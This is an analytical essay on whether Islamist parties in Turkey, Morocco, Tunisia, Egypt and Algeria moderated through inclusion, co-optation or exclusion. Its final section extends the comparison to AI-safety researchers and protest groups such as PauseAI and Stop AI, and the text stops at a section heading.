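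### Whether the AKP was moderate or only constrained

*Muslim Democrats in Turkey and Egypt*, an article in the journal *Insight Turkey*, described the transformation of Turkey's Islamists into "Muslim democrats" as almost complete and attributed it to a mixture of democratic learning and constraints imposed by the establishment. Those constraints disappeared over the next decade, which tested whether the democratic learning would last without them.

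The decisive conflict began in 2007, when the AKP tried to elect one of its own as president. Until then, the president had often vetoed the party's laws and appointments. According to Kavasoglu and Koehler, secularists organised mass rallies and the army posted a warning on its website. A prosecutor then asked the Constitutional Court to close the party. In 2008 six of the eleven judges voted for closure, one fewer than the law required. The AKP kept winning elections and used its victories, along with constitutional changes, to reduce the power of the army and the courts.

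One interpretation is that the party had only ever been constrained. *A Religious Party Takes Hold* argues that it accepted the mechanics of electoral democracy but not its fundamental values. Erdoğan's 1996 interview supports this view, as does the fact that the party changed after its opponents lost power. Tezcür, however, concluded that the AKP's leaders were already moderate before the party entered elections. Yilmaz's evidence about the innovationists seems to contradict this, but it comes mostly from before the 1997 intervention, and the AKP was founded in 2001. If Tezcür and Yilmaz are both right, the leaders changed in about four years, while the state was prosecuting them. They may have changed their minds, but the prosecutions also gave them a strong reason to pretend.

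Pelin Ayan Musil, in an article that Steuer introduces, places the turning point between 2007 and 2012. The early AKP tried to reform the state by building consensus, but it then began to attack the establishment in the name of "the people", an approach she calls inclusionary populism. In her view this was still democratising, because the establishment was undemocratic. But it made compromise harder, and once the party defined "the people" by identity, it could treat its opponents as outsiders. On this account, the AKP changed because of how it won its struggle with the establishment, not because it had been hiding a plan.

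The party's authoritarian rule and its Islamism also need separate explanations. Only 2.3 percent of the AKP speeches that Kavasoglu and Koehler scored contained any Islamist rhetoric, although it became more frequent and intense after 2015. Turkey's secular generals had jailed their rivals without wanting sharia, so an Islamist party might permanently moderate its religious aims and still become authoritarian. Tabaar and Yildirim (2020), in *Religious Parties and Ideological Change*, argue that religious parties in Turkey and Iran continually remake their religious narratives in response to perceived threats. If so, the AKP's religious language is a poor guide to any fixed beliefs.

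Kavasoglu and Koehler define moderation as accepting the norms and rules of the existing political order. This definition works well for a party entering the political system, but it is of little use for a party strong enough to write the rules, as the AKP was by 2015, because such a party can meet the definition by following its own rules.

The inclusion–moderation hypothesis has a similar limit, because the incentives it relies on weaken once a party has no strong rivals. The AKP's record is strong evidence against the claim that moderation lasts once a party has faced voters for long enough, but weaker evidence against the claim that inclusion moderates a party with strong rivals. "Constrained" seems a better description than "moderated" for Erdoğan and the leaders who stayed with him. It fits Ali Babacan less well, since he ran economic policy for years but left in 2019 and founded an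 opposition party.

### The New Welfare Party

Erbakan's movement had faced harder-line rivals before. In 1976, 16 National Salvation deputies stopped attending the party's meetings in parliament. They accused him of relying on the "contemptible ways of politics" at the expense of religious study. They objected partly because their religious brotherhoods resented being left out of the leadership. They founded the Order Party before the 1977 election, in which it did badly.

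Erbakan's son Fatih had more success against the AKP. He founded the New Welfare Party in 2018, supported Erdoğan in the 2023 elections, and then ran his own candidates in the local elections of March 2024. He attacked the government for allowing trade with Israel to continue during the war in Gaza and demanded higher pensions. His party took about 6.2 percent of the vote, the third-largest share, and won the cities of Şanlıurfa and Yozgat. The AKP came second nationally for the first time, with 35.5 percent against 37.8 percent for the secular Republican People's Party.

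In April, nine days after the vote, the government restricted exports to Israel, and in May it suspended all trade. The timing suggests that losing religious voters affected its policy, but the government said it imposed the April restrictions because Israel had refused to let Turkey airdrop aid into Gaza.

Economic discontent must account for part of New Welfare's vote. Inflation was close to 70 percent, and pensions had fallen far behind prices. In the parliamentary election of May 2023, before the war in Gaza, New Welfare won 2.8 percent, while the AKP and its nationalist ally together won about 45.7 percent. In March 2024 those two parties took about 40.5 percent. Even if all of New Welfare's new supporters came from them, its gain of 3.4 points would account for only about two-thirds of their 5.2-point loss. The comparison is rough, because turnout fell and parties made different local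 alliances.

These totals do not show how many people switched because of Gaza and how many because of their pensions. For many voters the two were probably connected. A pensioner who had become poorer could punish Erdoğan by voting for New Welfare without helping the secular opposition, and trade with Israel gave her a religious reason to do so. To separate the two motives, a survey would have to ask the same people about both issues before and after they switched. If pensioners who knew little about the trade dispute switched as often as those who followed it closely, prices would be the better explanation.

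New Welfare is also an imperfect example of a credibility cost, because the AKP had become the regime it once dealt with, and religious voters were judging its record in office. Support for such a rival may be limited. Dalacoura, in *Islamism in Republican Turkey*, argues that Islamism, defined narrowly as a programme to restructure politics and society on Islamic principles, will remain a movement of important but limited appeal. In a close race, that appeal can still draw away enough votes for the AKP to lose a city.

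### Why the PKK returned to war in 2004

Turkish courts have closed Kurdish parties, including in 1993, 1994, 2003 and 2009, as well as Islamist ones. But Kurdish politicians shared their supporters with an armed group, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which began fighting the state in 1984. In 1999 Turkey captured the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, and the group stopped fighting and gave up its demand for a separate state.

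Between 1999 and 2004, hoping to join the European Union, Turkey abolished the death penalty, loosened its rules on parties and the press, and allowed limited broadcasting in Kurdish, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Defying the Democracy Cure*. In 2004, when a peaceful settlement looked more possible than ever, the PKK ended its ceasefire.

Tezcür (2010), in *When democratization radicalizes*, attributes this to competition for Kurdish supporters. The reforms let the AKP compete for Kurdish votes, and it was gaining ground against Kurdish parties. The threat was realistic because, as *Kurdish Nationalism and Identity in Turkey* notes, election results in Kurdish areas do not closely match voters' ethnic identity, and many Kurds vote for parties that oppose Kurdish nationalism. Fighting was a way for the PKK to avoid becoming irrelevant when it could no longer plausibly present itself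 as the only voice of Turkey's Kurds and, with less repression to anger young people, would have had trouble finding recruits.

The AKP was offering Kurds an alternative to armed struggle, not competing to lead it, so this is not quite outbidding. Bueno de Mesquita's 2008 model is a closer fit because it also predicts that a better legal route can make an armed group more extreme.

Tezcür drew on fieldwork, original documents and statistics. One technique, ecological inference, uses district totals to estimate how members of a group voted. It is useful where reliable individual records are lacking, but it depends on strong assumptions. If half of a district's voters are Kurds and the AKP wins 40 percent of the vote, the party may have won 40 percent of each group, or 80 percent of the Kurds and none of the others.

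Later events partly fit the argument. Reform slowed after 2005, the AKP's strength in the Kurdish region declined, and in 2009 the PKK declared a temporary ceasefire. But the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 had also changed conditions around the PKK's bases there, which could have influenced the group's decision to fight again.

The return to war in 2015 is harder to explain this way. That June, during a peace process, the pro-Kurdish Peoples' Democratic Party won 13 percent of the vote, the most a Kurdish-led party had ever won, and deprived the AKP of its majority. Fighting resumed within two months, after an Islamic State bombing killed more than 30 young activists in the border town of Suruç and inflamed Kurdish opinion. The AKP was losing Kurdish voters at the time, so its competition cannot have threatened the PKK. The legal Kurdish party's success might have threatened the PKK commanders'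 authority instead, but the government also had a motive for confrontation, because it wanted nationalist votes in a repeat election.

### The PKK's decision to disband

The latest attempt at peace began in October 2024, when Devlet Bahçeli, the nationalist leader allied with Erdoğan, unexpectedly suggested that Öcalan might address parliament and declare the PKK's struggle over. The next day, attackers killed five people at an aerospace company near Ankara. The PKK claimed the attack but said it had been planned long before and was unrelated to the talks. If the attack was meant to derail the talks, it failed, because both sides continued them.

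Öcalan called on the PKK to disband in February 2025. The PKK declared a ceasefire within days, and in May it announced that a congress had voted to dissolve the group and end the armed struggle. Thirty fighters burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq in July. In October the PKK said it was withdrawing its remaining fighters from Turkey.

No sizeable faction broke away to continue the war during 2025. Öcalan's authority may explain much of this. Like the pope in Kalyvas's Belgian case, he could tell radicals to stop and expect most of them to obey, even after 26 years in prison. The PKK had also failed to win by force, so dissenters could not easily promise followers a better result.

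The clearest refusal came from Mazloum Abdi, who commanded the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces, a separate organisation from the PKK. He welcomed Öcalan's appeal but said it did not apply to his fighters in Syria. Turkey regarded his force as an extension of the PKK. The force had its own command, territory and negotiations with the government in Damascus, so it was not a splinter group. But its position meant that a Kurdish force with historical ties to the PKK could remain armed after the PKK had disbanded.

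The PKK's leaders asked for laws that would let former fighters return to civilian life and politics, and for better conditions for Öcalan. Without such laws, fighters who disarmed risked prison in Turkey or a life in exile. The state had also removed many elected Kurdish mayors and, in 2016, jailed Selahattin Demirtaş, the best-known leader among Kurdish politicians. Commanders who opposed disarmament could cite this record as a real grievance.

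## Parties that governed and parties that were banned in other countries

Morocco's Justice and Development Party (PJD) shares its name with Turkey's AKP, but it never overcame the unelected authorities above it. It led the government from 2011 to 2021, while the king kept control of foreign policy, defence, internal security and economic strategy. According to Brookings' *The end of the Moroccan "model"*, the party obeyed in return for access to office, survival and legal status. In September 2021 it fell from 125 of parliament's 395 seats to 13. Five years later, in opposition, it won 54 seats.

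### The PJD's second term

Holding office did not hurt the PJD at first. In 2016, after its first five years in government, it won more seats than it had in 2011. But it needed coalition partners, and the National Rally of Independents (RNI), a party close to the palace, set conditions that the PJD's popular leader, Abdelilah Benkirane, would not accept. In 2017 the king used the resulting delay to replace Benkirane with a party colleague, Saad Eddine Othmani, who accepted the conditions.

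Othmani's government then made concessions that offended the Unity and Reform Movement, the religious association that gave the PJD its ideas and many of its volunteers. It agreed to have science taught in French. In December 2020 it accepted the palace's decision to establish full relations with Israel. PJD leaders could have opposed that decision only by resigning together and breaking with the king. Mohammed Masbah, whom Brookings quotes, argues that the palace had by then "fully coopted" the party and that this alienated its voters.

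The PJD's loss of activists was visible before the 2021 vote. Elcano Royal Institute's *The Moroccan elections of 2021* reports that the party found 16,310 candidates for the 2015 municipal elections but only 8,681 in 2021, while the RNI went from 14,617 to 25,492. Candidate numbers are a good measure of a party's base because they count people willing to work for the party in public. But they don't measure anger alone, because local politicians from nearly every party defected before the 2021 vote, most often to the RNI, which they expected to win. An ambitious councillor would have left the weakened PJD whatever he thought of Israel.

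The state also changed the electoral law against the PJD's wishes. Seats in a Moroccan district go first to parties that fill a quota of votes, and then to those with the largest remainders. The quota used to be valid votes divided by seats, but the new law uses registered voters instead of valid votes. In a district with four seats, 200,000 registered voters and 80,000 valid votes, four parties might win 40,000, 18,000, 12,000 and 10,000 votes. Under the old quota of 20,000, the first party takes two seats and the next two take one each. No party reaches the new quota of 50,000, so each gets one seat.

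Middle East Eye's *Is the era of Islamists coming to an end?* lists this amendment among the ways the monarchy helped to remove the PJD. The amendment was probably meant to help remove the party, but by 2021 the PJD was too weak for it to matter. Elcano credits the amendment with the only four district seats the PJD won. The party's other nine seats came from regional lists reserved for women. Outright manipulation is harder to rule out, because the Carnegie Endowment reports that election offices in the major cities withheld their records from party representatives, especially the PJD's.

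### Where Moroccan voters went

The voters the PJD lost in 2021 did not vote for a more radical Islamist party, because none was on the ballot. MIPA's *How Morocco's Islamist party fell from grace* notes that the parties with the most seats were all loyal to the palace. Justice and Spirituality, a large Islamist movement that rejects the king's religious authority, called for a boycott, so any sympathisers it gained from the PJD would have shown up as abstainers. *Assabah*, a Moroccan newspaper, reported that Salafi voters deserted the PJD because it had not secured the release of Salafi prisoners, but a single press report cannot show how many did.

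Turnout rose from about 42 percent in 2016 to about 51 percent in 2021, but this doesn't rule out mass abstention among urban Islamists. Morocco held its municipal and parliamentary elections on the same day in 2021, and rural areas, where the PJD was weak, voted much more heavily than the cities. In one Casablanca constituency, only 19.8 percent of voters took part. By some estimates, up to a quarter of the ballots in urban constituencies were spoiled. The PJD lost about 1.3 million votes while the total number of ballots grew by about 2.5 million, so new rural voters could easily have offset a large drop in Islamist turnout in the cities.

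The election of 23 September 2026 partly reversed the defeat. According to ABC News' *Morocco's Authenticity and Modernity Party wins parliamentary election* (2026), the Authenticity and Modernity Party (PAM), founded in 2008 by a childhood friend of the king, came first with 97 seats. The RNI fell to 66, and the PJD said it would stay in opposition. In allAfrica's *Maroc* (2026), the political scientist Mustapha El Mnasfi attributes the PJD's recovery to its traditional voters, anger at the RNI over living conditions, and the party's campaign against relations with Israel. Othmani had accepted those relations as PJD prime minister less than six years earlier, so some voters evidently forgave the party, or blamed him and the palace instead.

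The PJD's recovery was modest in votes. Alyaoum24's *Map of the Votes* (2026) gives the party 696,031 votes in the local districts, up from 322,758 in 2021 but less than half of the roughly 1.6 million it won in 2016. The three governing parties together lost nearly 2.3 million votes. Even if every new PJD voter had come from them, this would explain only a sixth of their losses. Most of the rest must have stayed at home, since turnout fell to 38 percent. Nearly a fifth of those who did vote cast blank or invalid ballots.

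### The ordinary cost of governing

Parties that govern usually lose votes even when nobody accuses them of betrayal. Peter Nannestad and Martin Paldam, in *The Cost of Ruling* (2002), put the average loss for governments in established democracies at 2 to 3 percentage points per term. A credibility cost has to be a loss beyond this usual one, because otherwise every defeated government would count as co-opted.

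The PJD is more comparable to the parties that replaced it in government than to parties in Western democracies, because ministers in Morocco take the blame for the palace's decisions. The table combines Alyaoum24's vote totals with the turnout figures in Dominican Republic Post's *Morocco's elections* (2026). It shows each party's votes as a share of all ballots cast because turnout varied so widely.

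| Party | Period | Role | Change in votes | Approximate share of ballots cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJD | 2016–2021 | Led the government | −80% | 24% to 4% |
| RNI | 2021–2026 | Led the government | −66% | 23% to 12% |
| Istiqlal | 2021–2026 | Junior partner | −41% | 14% to 12% |
| PAM | 2021–2026 | Junior partner | −25% | 15% to 17% |
| PJD | 2021–2026 | Opposition | +116% | 4% to 12% |

The PJD and the RNI started from almost the same share. The RNI, a party of businessmen and local notables with no radical past to betray, lost about half of its share after one term, so much of the PJD's defeat looks like what any party would suffer after leading a Moroccan government. But the PJD lost 20 points and the RNI lost 11, and a credibility cost should appear roughly in that nine-point difference.

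Other factors could help explain the PJD's defeat. The party faced voters after a pandemic year in which the economy shrank by 7 percent, and it ran most of the big cities, where its record was patchy. It had also been in office twice as long as at the 2016 election, although its gains that year make voter fatigue a weaker explanation. The case for a credibility cost rests more on the missing candidates and the quarrel with the Unity and Reform Movement than on the size of the defeat.

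Parties in democracies can also lose credibility by joining a government, though an autocrat can impose more humiliating terms. Britain's Liberal Democrats had promised to oppose higher university tuition fees, joined a coalition in 2010 that tripled them, and fell from 23 percent of the vote to 8 percent at the next election. Joost van Spanje's *Keeping the Rascals In* (2011) found that in established democracies, parties that had campaigned against the political establishment lost more from governing than other parties did.

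### Ennahda in government

Tunisia's Ennahda governed in a system much closer to a democracy. It won 37 percent of the vote in 2011, after the uprising that overthrew President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, and formed a coalition with two secular parties. It dropped its attempt to include a mention of sharia in the constitution, and in January 2014 it handed power to a caretaker government to end a political crisis. It came second in that autumn's election with 69 seats, behind the secular party Nidaa Tounes, according to RANE's *How Democratization Can Help Fight Radical Islam* (2014). Ennahda then joined its rival's government as a junior partner.

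Ennahda's vote fell from about 1.5 million in 2011 to 950,000 in 2014 and 560,000 in 2019. Its share of the vote fell by about 9 percentage points and then by another 8, each drop at least three times what a governing party normally loses after a term in office. It still came first in 2019 because its opponents had splintered. The Economist's *What next for Islamists in the Arab world?* notes that Ennahda was still the biggest party in parliament when President Kais Saied suspended the assembly in July 2021.

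In 2019, Ennahda lost some of its voters to a harder-line rival, the Karama (Dignity) Coalition, which attacked the remnants of the old regime and took uncompromising positions on religion. Karama won about 170,000 votes, while Ennahda's total fell by about 390,000 from 2014. Even if all of Karama's supporters came from Ennahda, more than half of the lost voters went elsewhere. Turnout fell from about 68 percent to 42 percent between the two elections, so abstention is the most likely explanation for the rest. Ennahda had lost even more votes in 2014, when it had no comparable rival on its right.

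Ennahda's more dangerous competitor was Ansar al-Sharia, a Salafi movement rather than a party. Former prisoners founded it in the spring of 2011, and it recruited young men in poor neighbourhoods. Ennahda's leaders first tried to persuade it to operate legally, but their government banned it as a terrorist organisation in August 2013, after the murders of two left-wing politicians. Several thousand Tunisians later went to fight in Syria and Iraq.

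The movement was already organising before Ennahda took office, so these recruits were not simply a result of Ennahda's moderation. Many of its members had been children when Ben Ali destroyed Ennahda's branches, so they had never belonged to the party. They were a new hostile faction that Ennahda could not control. An amnesty, weak policing and a war abroad made recruiting easier, and Ennahda's compromises may have done so too.

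### The Nour Party and the removal of Morsi

Egypt's Nour Party, which Salafi preachers from Alexandria founded in 2011, made a deal but did not get to govern. It had led a bloc that won more than a quarter of the vote in the 2011–12 parliamentary election, second to the Muslim Brotherhood. On 3 July 2013 a Nour official stood with other politicians and clerics beside General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi as he announced the removal of the Brotherhood's president, Mohamed Morsi. Nour's leaders said they wanted to avoid bloodshed. They also kept their party legal and their preachers at work while the state crushed their main Islamist competitor.

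At the next parliamentary election, in 2015, Nour won only about a dozen seats. It had held no ministries since the coup, so the defeat can't be explained by the support that parties ordinarily lose by governing. Salafis who had joined the protests for Morsi accused the party of treason, so Nour looks like a clear example of a credibility cost.

The election is poor evidence of the cause. Most seats in 2015 went to individual candidates, under a system that favoured rich and well-connected men, and Nour contested only half of the list districts. By then the press and much of the state were hostile to all Islamists. A sizeable group had also left Nour to found the Watan Party around the start of 2013, months before the coup.

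Nour's former voters had no legal Islamist party to its right that the regime would have let win. Turnout was about 28 percent, roughly half the level of four years earlier, so abstention is again the most plausible explanation for the party's lost votes. Some former voters may have supported government-backed candidates. Nobody has a reliable count of how many joined armed groups.

In all three countries, most voters who left their parties seem to have stopped voting. This is better for a ruler than a surge in support for a hostile faction, but abstainers have not necessarily accepted his rule. In Morocco, the 2025 protests over jobs, schools and hospitals came from young people outside the parties.

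### Algeria after the cancelled election

In January 1992, Algeria's army cancelled an election that the Islamic Salvation Front was on course to win. It forced the president to resign, banned the party in March and sent thousands of the party's members to camps in the Sahara. The civil war that followed is thought to have killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people.

In *Why Muslims Rebel* (2003), which concentrates on Algeria and Egypt in the 1990s, Mohammed Hafez argues that Islamists revolt when a state shuts them out of politics and then represses them both reactively and indiscriminately. Reactive repression comes after a movement has mobilised, when its members already have organisation, money and expectations to defend. Indiscriminate repression falls on supporters and bystanders as well as leaders and militants.

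Indiscriminate repression makes staying quiet less safe. Suppose a sympathiser runs a 40 percent risk of arrest or death if he joins the rebels. If the police pursue only fighters, his risk at home may be 1 percent, so joining adds 39 points. If they round up every young man who attended the wrong mosque, his risk at home may be 30 percent. Joining then adds only 10 points, and the rebels can give him a gun and a hiding place.

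Algeria fits the argument well, though armed militancy there began before the ban. Some militants had belonged to an armed group in the 1980s or fought in Afghanistan, and militants attacked a border post at Guemmar in November 1991, a month before the first round of the election. The election's cancellation probably added recruits to this existing core from among people who had expected to win by voting.

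The war also produced extreme outbidding. The Armed Islamic Group rejected elections, dialogue and truces, and killed members of the Front who favoured a settlement. In 1994 Front loyalists formed the Islamic Salvation Army, partly to take the insurgency back from this rival. The moderates had lost credibility because they relied on an election that the army then cancelled, so the movement's hostile faction grew even though they had made no deal with the regime.

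### Why some armed groups stopped

Omar Ashour's *The De-Radicalization of Jihadists* (2009) explains why armed Islamist groups give up violence through a combination of repression, inducements, contact with outsiders and trusted leaders. Algeria illustrates this combination. The Islamic Salvation Army was under attack from both the state and the Armed Islamic Group when its commander, Madani Mezrag, negotiated with the Algerian military and declared a ceasefire in 1997. His units largely obeyed him. The state offered an amnesty, and the force disbanded in 2000.

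The Armed Islamic Group had no leader who could have done this. The security forces killed one commander after another, and rival chiefs purged each other's followers. The group massacred villagers and broke into factions, one of which, the Salafi Group for Preaching and Combat, later joined al-Qaeda. Killing its leaders weakened the group militarily but also removed the people with whom the state could have reached a settlement.

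In Egypt, the jailed leaders of the Islamic Group, which had fought the state for years, announced a ceasefire in July 1997. They did not yet control all the group's members, and four months later gunmen from the group killed 62 people at Luxor. The group did not return to violence after that. The government eventually let the leaders tour the prisons to persuade their followers, and they wrote books rejecting their earlier religious arguments for violence. The authorities released thousands of members.

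Part of Ashour's explanation risks being circular, because the best evidence that followers trusted a leader is that they obeyed him when he told them to stop fighting. Avoiding this would require measuring his authority before he gave that order, perhaps by whether distant units had obeyed earlier ones. Both groups that stopped had also been losing. Their leaders may have seen that another year of fighting would bring only more deaths, in which case inducements and religious revisions made surrender easier but did not cause it.

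Still, the combination is more informative than repression alone. The Algerian state repressed all of these groups severely, so severity cannot explain why Mezrag's force stopped fighting and the Armed Islamic Group did not.

### Moderation in prison and exile

Ennahda's earlier history is the main evidence that exclusion can moderate a party. Its members ran as independents in 1989 and officially won about 15 percent of the vote. Over the next few years Ben Ali jailed thousands of Ennahda members, and the party's leader, Rached Ghannouchi, spent two decades in exile, mostly in London. Yet when the party returned in 2011, it was ready to share power with secularists.

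Francesco Cavatorta and Fabio Merone, in *Moderation through Exclusion?* (2013), argue that repression by the state and rejection by society both helped to moderate Ennahda. Many Tunisians had not wanted the Islamist state that Ennahda offered, and had tolerated or welcomed the crackdown on the party. This forced its leaders to ask why their message had failed. Exiles and secular dissidents also came to share an enemy, and in 2005 Ennahda and several secular groups began to agree on common principles, including the equality of women.

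Exclusion may account for only part of the change. Ghannouchi's movement had already endorsed multiparty politics in 1981, before the worst repression. Exile in London kept him out of Tunisian politics but gave him daily experience of a liberal democracy, so some of the change may have come from a kind of inclusion abroad. The leaders who came home in 2011 were those who had stayed loyal for twenty years. Members who drew harsher lessons from prison had time to leave for other movements, and their departure would make the party look milder.

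The party's moderation did not depend on any realistic hope of being allowed back, unlike that of the new parties formed after Turkey closed their predecessors. But exclusion may have done harm elsewhere. Ben Ali's police left young Islamists without a legal organisation or experienced leaders, and Ansar al-Sharia's founders met in his prisons.

### The Brotherhood after 2013

By Hafez's criteria, Egypt should have seen a large Islamist revolt after 2013. The Brotherhood had won a presidential election a year before the army removed it from power. In August 2013 security forces cleared its protest camp at Rabaa al-Adawiya Square in Cairo, killing at least 817 people, according to Human Rights Watch. The authorities arrested tens of thousands. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates designated the Brotherhood a terrorist organisation (Freer and Mahmood 2023).

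Some Brotherhood members did turn to violence. The organization split between older leaders who insisted on peaceful methods and a faction around Mohamed Kamal that wanted to confront the state. Small armed groups, including Hasm, began attacking policemen and officials, and Egyptian investigators tied them to Kamal's faction. Police killed Kamal in October 2016, and the attacks soon dwindled. The far deadlier insurgency in the Sinai was mostly the work of a jihadist group that had existed before the coup and despised the Brotherhood for taking part in elections.

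Most Brothers were imprisoned, went into exile or fell silent. This suggests that exclusion and indiscriminate repression together make revolt more likely but are not sufficient to cause it. Egypt's army was united and far stronger than its opponents, and the Brotherhood's elders could cite Algeria as proof of where armed revolt led. They had also spent decades building an organisation around patience. This does not show that the ban moderated anyone, because members of an organisation that cannot meet have few ways to show what they now believe.

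### Which parties rulers admit

The bans on Algeria's Front and Ennahda and the crackdown on the Brotherhood led to three different outcomes, so exclusion has no single effect. It is much harder to tell whether inclusion would have done better, because rulers choose whom to include. Algeria's generals banned the Front but let Mahfoud Nahnah, a more accommodating Islamist, run for president in 1995 and later gave his party ministries. Egypt's generals banned the Brotherhood and tolerated Nour. Morocco's palace admitted the PJD, which accepted the king's supremacy, and kept out Justice and Spirituality. Elfehaim (2026), in *Morocco's 2026 Legislative Elections Amid Rising Voter Apathy*, describes this as the palace's habit since independence of splitting opposition parties or drawing them into a "loyal opposition".

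Suppose a country has ten radical parties. Five would never take up arms, and the other five each have an even chance of doing so, whether or not they are legal. The ruler can tell the two groups apart, so he licenses the first and bans the second. We would then expect half of the banned parties to rebel and none of the licensed ones, even though legal status had no effect on whether any party rebelled.

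The timing of bans is another problem. Algeria's army intervened because the Front was about to win, so the party was unusually able to fight back. A ban on a party with 2 percent of the vote might have gone almost unnoticed.

Following one party through several changes of fortune avoids some of these difficulties, and the PJD is the most useful case. It gained votes in its first term, lost most of them after the palace replaced its leader, and regained some in opposition. But the palace decided when each change came, and the economy changed too. Parties have also rarely experienced only repression or only co-optation. Abdel Ghafar and Hess (2018) note in *Islamist parties in North Africa* that the Moroccan, Tunisian and Egyptian movements had all been through both before 2011.

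Algeria leaves the largest gap in the evidence, because the army intervened before anyone could find out whether the Islamic Salvation Front would govern as cautiously as Belgium's Catholics did after 1884 or abolish elections. The war that followed is strong evidence that cancelling an election a mass party is winning can be disastrous, but it is not evidence that letting the Front take office would have been safe.

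## Groups that work with AI companies and groups that refuse

People who fear advanced AI have to decide whether to work with the companies that build it, much as opposition parties decide whether to deal with a ruler. Humans run these companies, and critics can sue them, shame them or lobby governments against them. The critics' dealings with companies are therefore only indirect evidence about how a group might fare in a settlement with an AI. A company also cannot license or ban its critics, so inclusion and exclusion in the earlier sense hardly arise. It can still co-opt them with jobs, money and access, and anyone who dislikes the result can start a rival group.

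Some people who are worried about AI have jobs at leading laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where they try to make the systems safer. Others campaign lawfully for a pause in development, and a few block the laboratories' doors.

### Safety researchers in the laboratories

An AI company may give a safety researcher a salary and access to unreleased systems even though she considers its product dangerous. This looks like co-optation if she gives up public opposition in return. The usual defence is that insiders have influence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with winning significant computing power for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. It also describes the worry that companies use such work for "safetywashing" while they build ever more powerful models.

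Stop AI, the group that blocks doors, calls AI safety "an illusion", arguing that no experiment could prove that a system smarter than people would stay harmless for ever. If that is right, safety researchers cannot succeed and mainly make their employers look responsible. An adviser to the group argued in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* that Anthropic's early researchers sped up AI development while giving flawed safety reasons for it. This charge concerns the effects of their work, so it could be true even if they never changed their minds about the danger.

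These attacks do not show that the researchers lost followers, since most of the researchers had never led a movement. Some people have left the industry to join the campaigns, though no one seems to have counted them. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says that the group's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers once worked in the industry and quit over the direction of AI. They left because of the technology, not because of a colleague's bargain with an employer, and the campaign they joined is law-abiding.

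Insiders have also kept speaking out. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it (Yildirim 2026, *Politicians to Humanity*). The essay appeared days after a former employee's warning about AI had brought Anthropic intense criticism. Co-opted opponents are expected to stop making such demands. But a request for government action has little effect on a company while the government declines to act, so the signatures are better evidence of what employees believe than of how much they can change.

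### How Stop AI separated from PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in it before they started Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to break the law, for example by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, and PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out." Morgan (2026) gives a gentler account in *Inside the AI resistance*, in which the two men met through PauseAI, discovered that they both believed in civil disobedience and formed a group that permitted it.

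The groups also want different things. PauseAI wants a pause on the most powerful general-purpose systems, eventually under a binding treaty. Stop AI wants a permanent ban and the destruction of every general-purpose model at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one of its organisers described a plan to block the company's gate and return after each arrest until a court kept the protesters in custody. They would then argue at trial that they had acted to prevent a greater harm.

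Two hard-liners thus left a moderate group and founded a more militant one, as the rival prediction suggests. But PauseAI had no agreement with any company, and the quarrel was over whether to obey the law. The split is evidence that a group can lose its most determined activists through restraint, but it is not evidence about the effects of making a deal with a company. It is unknown how many others followed the founders, though even a few dozen would have mattered to a movement this small. According to da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group had spent less than $600,000 in about three years, and its largest AI safety protest drew 300 people.

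Da Rui and Fournes, who is PauseAI's chief executive, borrow a scheme from the strategist Bill Moyer, in which a movement needs rebels who force an issue onto the agenda as well as reformers who work inside institutions. They nevertheless refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since that group began, although it did organise a protest with Kirchner in February 2024, when he was campaigning under the name "No AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work.)

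Stop AI's supporters have directed much of their anger at people who share their fears. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes a protester who climbed on stage at a conference in February 2025 and called Neil Buddy Shah a murderer. Shah chairs the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic. Two months later a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who also warns about AI. Bengio keeps some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position, according to Fournes. PauseAI's radicalism therefore limits its support among respectable experts, although some of its own activists found it too moderate.

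### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

In 2026 PauseAI withdrew its endorsement from the leaders of PauseAI US, for reasons given in the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. PauseAI objected to attacks on people's character and said the movement would not win by "vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table". Elmore had written that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or to defend them. Commenters added that she had called for Nuremberg-style trials of the companies' employees, including safety researchers.

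One critic of Elmore thought that threatening safety researchers with trials would destroy a useful exchange, in which the researchers produce evidence about dangerous systems and campaigners take it to politicians. A commenter on the other side saw no reason for a popular movement to include the laboratories at all, arguing that their staff deserve no more say over the future than anyone else.

This dispute is closer to the argument about co-optation than the founding of Stop AI is, because it concerns how to treat the other side. However, PauseAI had only said it was willing to talk. Another commenter blamed the group's caution on donors, claiming that a large funder had refused to pay for advocacy and had left PauseAI afraid of giving offence. That is one person's interpretation, but the group was short of money. Da Rui and Fournes expected its funds to run out in October 2026, and in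 November *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described such groups as very underfunded. Poor organisations may moderate to please potential donors, even when their opponents have offered them nothing.

Elmore's approach also has a practical defence, which one participant summarised as the view that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, while naming and shaming brings in donations and recruits. This is outbidding through words alone. Another participant predicted that her reputation would drive donors away from PauseAI US. Both could be right if small donors like confrontation and large ones avoid it. Membership and income figures for the two organisations from before and after the break would help settle the matter, but none seem to be public.

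### The OpenAI lockdown of 2025

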